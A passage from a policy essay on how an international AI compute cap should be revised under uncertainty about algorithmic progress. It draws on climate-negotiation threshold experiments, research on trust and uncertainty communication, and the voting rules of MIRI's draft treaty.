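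The fog argument supports a low cap but doesn't determine a particular number, since 10^23 would be safer still. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would give up a great deal of value. The drafters also didn't want to catch hobbyists or ordinary computing by mistake, and larger runs are easier to detect, which favours a higher threshold. The 10^24 figure is their judgement about how to balance these concerns. It isn't based on a percentile because nobody has a credible distribution for where danger begins.

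As an invented example, suppose the danger level, meaning the compute at which danger begins with algorithms from the day of signing, has a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. With Ho's distribution for g, a cap with a 90% chance of still being below the danger level after one year would be 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP. If the panel then learned that g was exactly 10, the cap could rise only to 1.2 × 10^24. Uncertainty about the danger level makes up 88% of the total variance, so research on what models of a given size can do would at first help more than a better estimate of g. But if g is constant and nobody measures it again, uncertainty about the total efficiency gain grows every year and would overtake uncertainty about the danger level during the third year.

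## When hedged wording weakens or strengthens a revised cap

Uncertainty about g, or about where danger begins, can serve as an argument either for leaving a compute cap alone or for lowering it. Climate politics and laboratory experiments provide evidence of both effects, though none of it comes from a compute treaty. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on what the treaty requires governments to do when the evidence is weak.

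### A low grade as a reason to wait

Climate contrarians have often used scientists' own caveats to argue that governments should not act until knowledge is complete. The chapter on uncertainty in De Pryck and Hulme's book calls this a cynical use of uncertainty. A company facing a tenfold cut in its permitted training compute could use the words "medium confidence" in the same way. Without disputing the estimate of g, it could ask why governments were imposing such a large cut based on evidence that their own panel rated as middling.

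The best reply is that waiting makes sense only under certain conditions. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann et al., 2018) describes a game in which a group can suffer repeated losses. Waiting succeeded only if players knew when they had to contribute and could eliminate the risk by contributing. The first condition probably fails for AI. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after crossing it.

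MIRI staff gave this reply in the first article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article requires the parties to refrain from activities that materially advance toward superintelligence "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". This answers the general case for waiting, but governments that know only that g is probably above 2 can't use it to decide how far to lower a cap.

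### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Uncertainty can also weaken a treaty by changing what each government gains from cooperating, even if no one exploits the uncertainty. Barrett (2013) showed in theory that treaties can easily coordinate countries to avoid a catastrophe if everyone knows the threshold that triggers it and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not affect this result, but uncertainty about the threshold does.

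*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten and did not know the game was about climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost about €15, partly out of a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips.

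Before contributing, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. In the uncertain versions, a spinning wheel set the threshold, the loss or both after everyone had contributed, with all values in the range equally likely.

| Version | Threshold | Loss per person | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 chips | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
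| Uncertain loss | 150 chips | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold | 100–200 chips | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100–200 chips | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, the obvious plan is for each student to give 15 chips. A student who then holds back one chip saves €1 but loses €15, so almost everyone contributes. Making the loss uncertain changes little, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is far more than the €1 saved.

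When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. This saves the student €1 and costs €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the added risk and the €0.05 the chip would have earned. The same chip is worth ten times €0.20, or €2, to the group as a whole. Each student therefore gains by holding back chips that the group needs.

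Students facing an uncertain threshold also proposed higher group totals, averaging about 167 chips compared with about 150 in the other versions. But 82% gave less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. In their model, the widest range of thresholds that still supports full cooperation is:

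widest range = loss / (cost of a chip − what the chip earns its buyer)

In the game, this is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. The results fit well. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

The range of threshold uncertainty that still allows cooperation grows with the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €100, the formula would give 105 chips, and full cooperation would have been possible even with thresholds from 100 to 200. Governments that expect superintelligence to cause human extinction might therefore cooperate even though estimates of where AI becomes dangerous are uncertain by powers of ten, but governments that expect a modest loss would not. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test larger losses, so this is only what their model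 predicts.

### Whether better information restores cooperation

A panel that measures danger more precisely over time could help, but perhaps not enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in groups of six played a similar game over ten rounds. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups with the uncertain threshold learned that the range had narrowed.

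| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% |

The narrowest range clearly raised contributions in the second half. But with only ten groups per version, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

A follow-up with 750 people resembles a revised cap more closely, because the news was bad as well as precise. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, some groups started with a threshold of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was 135 to 165, or 145 to 155. They contributed much more after the news, but only 28% and 36%, respectively, reached 150 tokens. Groups that faced a threshold of 100 to 200 from the start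 did about as well, at 28%. Even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64% reached it, so certainty helps less when the goal is demanding.

Only the proposals and pledges that groups made after the news predicted their contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should submit new commitments when the evidence changes. For a compute treaty, that favours voting on the cap again after each review rather than relying on promises made at signing.

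In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor its probability distribution. Governments are now in the latter position with AI, because nobody has a credible distribution for the point at which it becomes dangerous. A panel that could produce one might improve cooperation, even if the distribution were wide.

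Players who fell short in these games faced only the common loss, whereas a government that broke a compute cap could also face its own penalty. The legal cap can be exact even if the danger level is unknown. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions like those that protected the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, because such restrictions can make joining worthwhile for each country as long as the others join. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has a similar measure, a presumption against selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

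With such penalties, uncertainty about the danger level would affect compliance less than it would affect whether governments sign and how low a cap they accept. Hiding that uncertainty behind a precise danger figure would be risky, because the false figure would lose its effect once other experts disputed it. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to research that Hurlstone and colleagues cite.

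### Authors who understate

Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they may hold a dramatic conclusion to a higher standard of proof than a mild one. They then understate the risk in their reports even when nobody pressures them to.

Sea-level rise is a common example. In 2007, IPCC authors did not assess how fast polar ice sheets might slide into the ocean, though they noted the omission. De Pryck and Hulme's book uses this case to argue that rigid uncertainty language can exclude unlikely but severe outcomes. If researchers estimating AI efficiency did the same, they would discard an estimate of g = 20 more readily than one of g = 2, and the revised cap would be too high.

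But the bias could also run the other way. Some people who estimate g want strict limits on AI, and the highest central estimate comes from the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it means a panel can't correct for understatement by simply raising its figures. The panel can instead require authors to report both ends of the distribution and explain any estimate they leave out.

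### What a stated range does to trust

Experiments suggest that officials lose little public trust by admitting uncertainty if they express it in numbers, though they often fear that loss. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

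The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the report's writers. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and trust in the writers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second experiment confirmed the result for the number but found no loss of trust in the writers. Across the project, which included a test on the BBC News website, people's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted a figure but not how they reacted to its uncertainty.

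Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19, with or without a range of 10 to 34%. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found similarly small effects for projections of future deaths. This is relevant to a cap, which depends partly on a forecast of g. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths.

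The range for g is also much wider than those in the experiments. The unemployment range was within 5% of the estimate, and the top of the hospital range was about three times the bottom. Ho's 80% interval for g, 2 to 50, spans a factor of 25, which negotiators would notice. Van der Bles and colleagues did find that doubling the width of the unemployment range made no significant difference, but they suspect that people had too little context to tell a wide range from a narrow one.

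The experiments also provide little evidence about confidence levels such as "medium confidence", which describe uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind a number. Kerr and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the number itself, and they tested only uncertainty about the number. The results therefore support printing a range for g, but they don't show whether adding a confidence level would reduce trust.

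### When the estimate moves

A panel that states its uncertainty from the start may lose less credibility when it revises an estimate. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people read a government message about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty.

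Suppose a panel reported g = 3 without a range, and a review a year later found that g had been 8. Developers could reasonably ask why they should believe the new figure. If the panel had given an 80% interval of 2 to 10, the same result would lie inside it. An interval protects the panel only partly, because trust still fell in the experiment, though by less, and a result outside the interval would embarrass the panel anyway. A panel could avoid that by publishing intervals wide enough to contain any result, but these would be useless for setting a cap.

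### Findings that governments have approved

A government may have more trouble rejecting a finding it has already approved, and court rulings provide some evidence of this. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from a 2007 IPCC report, which gave a range of 25 to 40% for developed countries. The court pointed to wide international agreement on that range, which the Netherlands had supported in climate talks. In 2025 the International Court of Justice relied mainly on IPCC reports in its advisory opinion on climate obligations, noting that participants accepted them as the best available science.

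The Dutch case shows that a court can use an uncertain finding, but the court enforced only the bottom of the range. A court that treated a range of 2 to 5 for g the same way would require a government only to halve its cap. The case is also weak evidence about approved wording, because the range came from a chapter of the IPCC report, not the approved summary.

Under MIRI's draft, published by If Anyone Builds It, a government that doubts another's compliance notifies that government, which has five days to clarify. If that does not settle the matter, an Executive Council of member governments can take up the dispute, but the draft does not provide for a court. Approved findings might influence the Council, though its members could still vote as they liked.

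### Using the tails to justify a lower cap

De Pryck and Hulme's book points out that a levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the upper end. Engineers can only build for the upper end if scientists report it. Likewise, a summary that gave only g = 10 would support a cap of 10^23 FLOP after one year. If the summary also reported Ho's 10% chance that g is above 50, a cautious government could use it to ask for a cap of 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

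Scher and colleagues reason this way about the starting cap. They note that societies routinely take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts see in AI.

The argument's weakness is that the tails of a distribution have the least evidence behind them. People also don't always insure against the worst case when they see it. In the 2012 threshold game, the best plan for the group was to contribute 200 chips, the top of the range, but only about a third of the students facing an uncertain threshold proposed it. Some thought a lower target would look more credible to the others.

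### One finding under three rules

If a treaty specifies what happens to the cap when evidence is weak, that rule determines whether a hedge raises or lowers the cap. Suppose the cap started at 10^24 FLOP, and after one year a panel reports that g was "likely above 2 (medium confidence)".

If the rule requires a high-confidence finding to cut the cap, the cap stays at 10^24 because the finding has only medium confidence. Opponents can then prevent a cut by keeping the confidence grade from rising, without having to show that g is low.

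A scheduled cut shifts the burden of proof to the party that wants to stop it. Suppose the cap falls threefold each year unless a high-confidence finding shows that progress was slower. "Likely above 2" does not show that, so the cap falls to 3.3 × 10^23. General complaints about uncertainty would not stop the cut either.

The third rule sets the cap at a fixed percentile, for example one that gives a 67% chance that permitted capability has not risen. The finding alone is not enough to calculate this cap, because it gives a floor for g but no distribution. It does imply that halving the cap would probably be too little, since g is likely to be above 2. With Ho's distribution, the 67% cap is 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

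The next table shows how the cap after one year would change if the panel assigned a different confidence level to the same finding. Under the percentile rule, the central estimate would stay at Ho's 10, and the panel would double the spread of the distribution for low confidence and halve it for high confidence. These adjustments are invented, but they resemble the ones for poorly assessed fish stocks.

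| Rule | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays unless evidence is strong | 10^24 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Falls on schedule unless evidence is strong | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 67% chance of success | 3.3 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^22 |

Less confidence keeps the cap high under the first rule, makes no difference under the second and lowers the cap under the third. A government that wanted a high cap would therefore argue for a lower confidence grade under the first rule and a higher one under the third. The effect of the percentile rule also depends on the tolerance. At 50%, the width of the distribution makes no difference and the cap is 10^23. At 33%, a wider distribution would raise the cap, because the parties would be accepting a cap that is probably too high.

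### The burden of proof in draft treaties

Existing drafts mix these rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a limit that also starts at 10^24 FLOP. An international agency could lift the limit only after acquiring "compelling evidence" that the agency could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so uncertainty keeps the limit in place. But the draft has no schedule for lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Governments review the limit at least once a year, and it stays the same unless they or the agency change it.

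MIRI's annotated draft has a faster procedure. The Director-General of the treaty's agency may change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. No country has a veto, so a single government could not cause a deadlock like the IPCC's.

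The If Anyone Builds It draft does not require any particular grade of evidence to change the cap. The Director-General could lower it on the day the panel published "likely above 2 (medium confidence)". After thirty days, however, the lower cap would need majority support, or eight votes if all 15 members voted. Otherwise, the cap would return to 10^24. Members who were unsure could cite the medium confidence grade as a reason to vote no.

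Drafters could reverse that default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force unless a majority rejected it. Uncertain members would then tend to leave the lower cap in place. The drawback is that the Director-General would be very powerful, although the council could recall them by a two-thirds vote.

The council would also have new evidence at later reviews. The agency may test models trained within the limits, and the results help determine whether the thresholds need revision. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matched an older one trained with 10^24, members could rely less on the panel's general estimate of g.

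### The cost of a cap that is too high or too low

A cap set too high may permit a model that nobody can reliably remove afterwards. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

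A cap that is too low blocks useful work. Scher and colleagues also expect their agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets. Existing models would stay in use, so the main loss would be what new ones could have done, for instance in medicine. Governments can raise a cap later, but that does not help patients who needed a treatment in the meantime. A cap that is too low could also lead countries to leave the treaty, which MIRI's draft allows with 12 months' notice.

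The next table shows how far each rule's cap would be from the correct cap after a year if g turned out to be 2 or 10.

| Rule | Cap (FLOP) | If g was 2 | If g was 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 10^24 | 2 times too high | 10 times too high |
| Falls on schedule | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.5 times too low | 3.3 times too high |
| 67% chance of success | 5.8 × 10^22 | About 9 times too low | 1.7 times too low |

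Governments could choose the percentile by comparing these costs. Suppose that a cap that is too high by some factor does k times as much harm as one that is too low by the same factor. Lowering the cap slightly does harm if it was already low enough, which has probability p, and prevents k times as much harm if it was not. The best cap is where the two balance:

p = k × (1 − p), so p = k / (k + 1)

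Choosing a 67% chance of success therefore implies that the parties consider a cap that is too high about twice as harmful as one that is too low. If they considered it nine times as harmful, they would choose 90%, which gives a cap of 2 × 10^22 FLOP with Ho's distribution. If they considered it 99 times as harmful, they would choose 99%, and the cap would be about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP in MIRI's draft, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller runs to enforce that cap.

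Exemptions can reduce the harm from a strict cap. Under MIRI's draft, an exemption for medical technology or another safe use needs a two-thirds vote of the council (ten of 15 members), while a change to the cap needs only a simple majority once the Director-General has proposed it. Raising the cap for everyone could therefore be easier than exempting a single medical project. If the parties want a cautious cap that doesn't block useful training, they should make exemptions easier to approve than a general increase.
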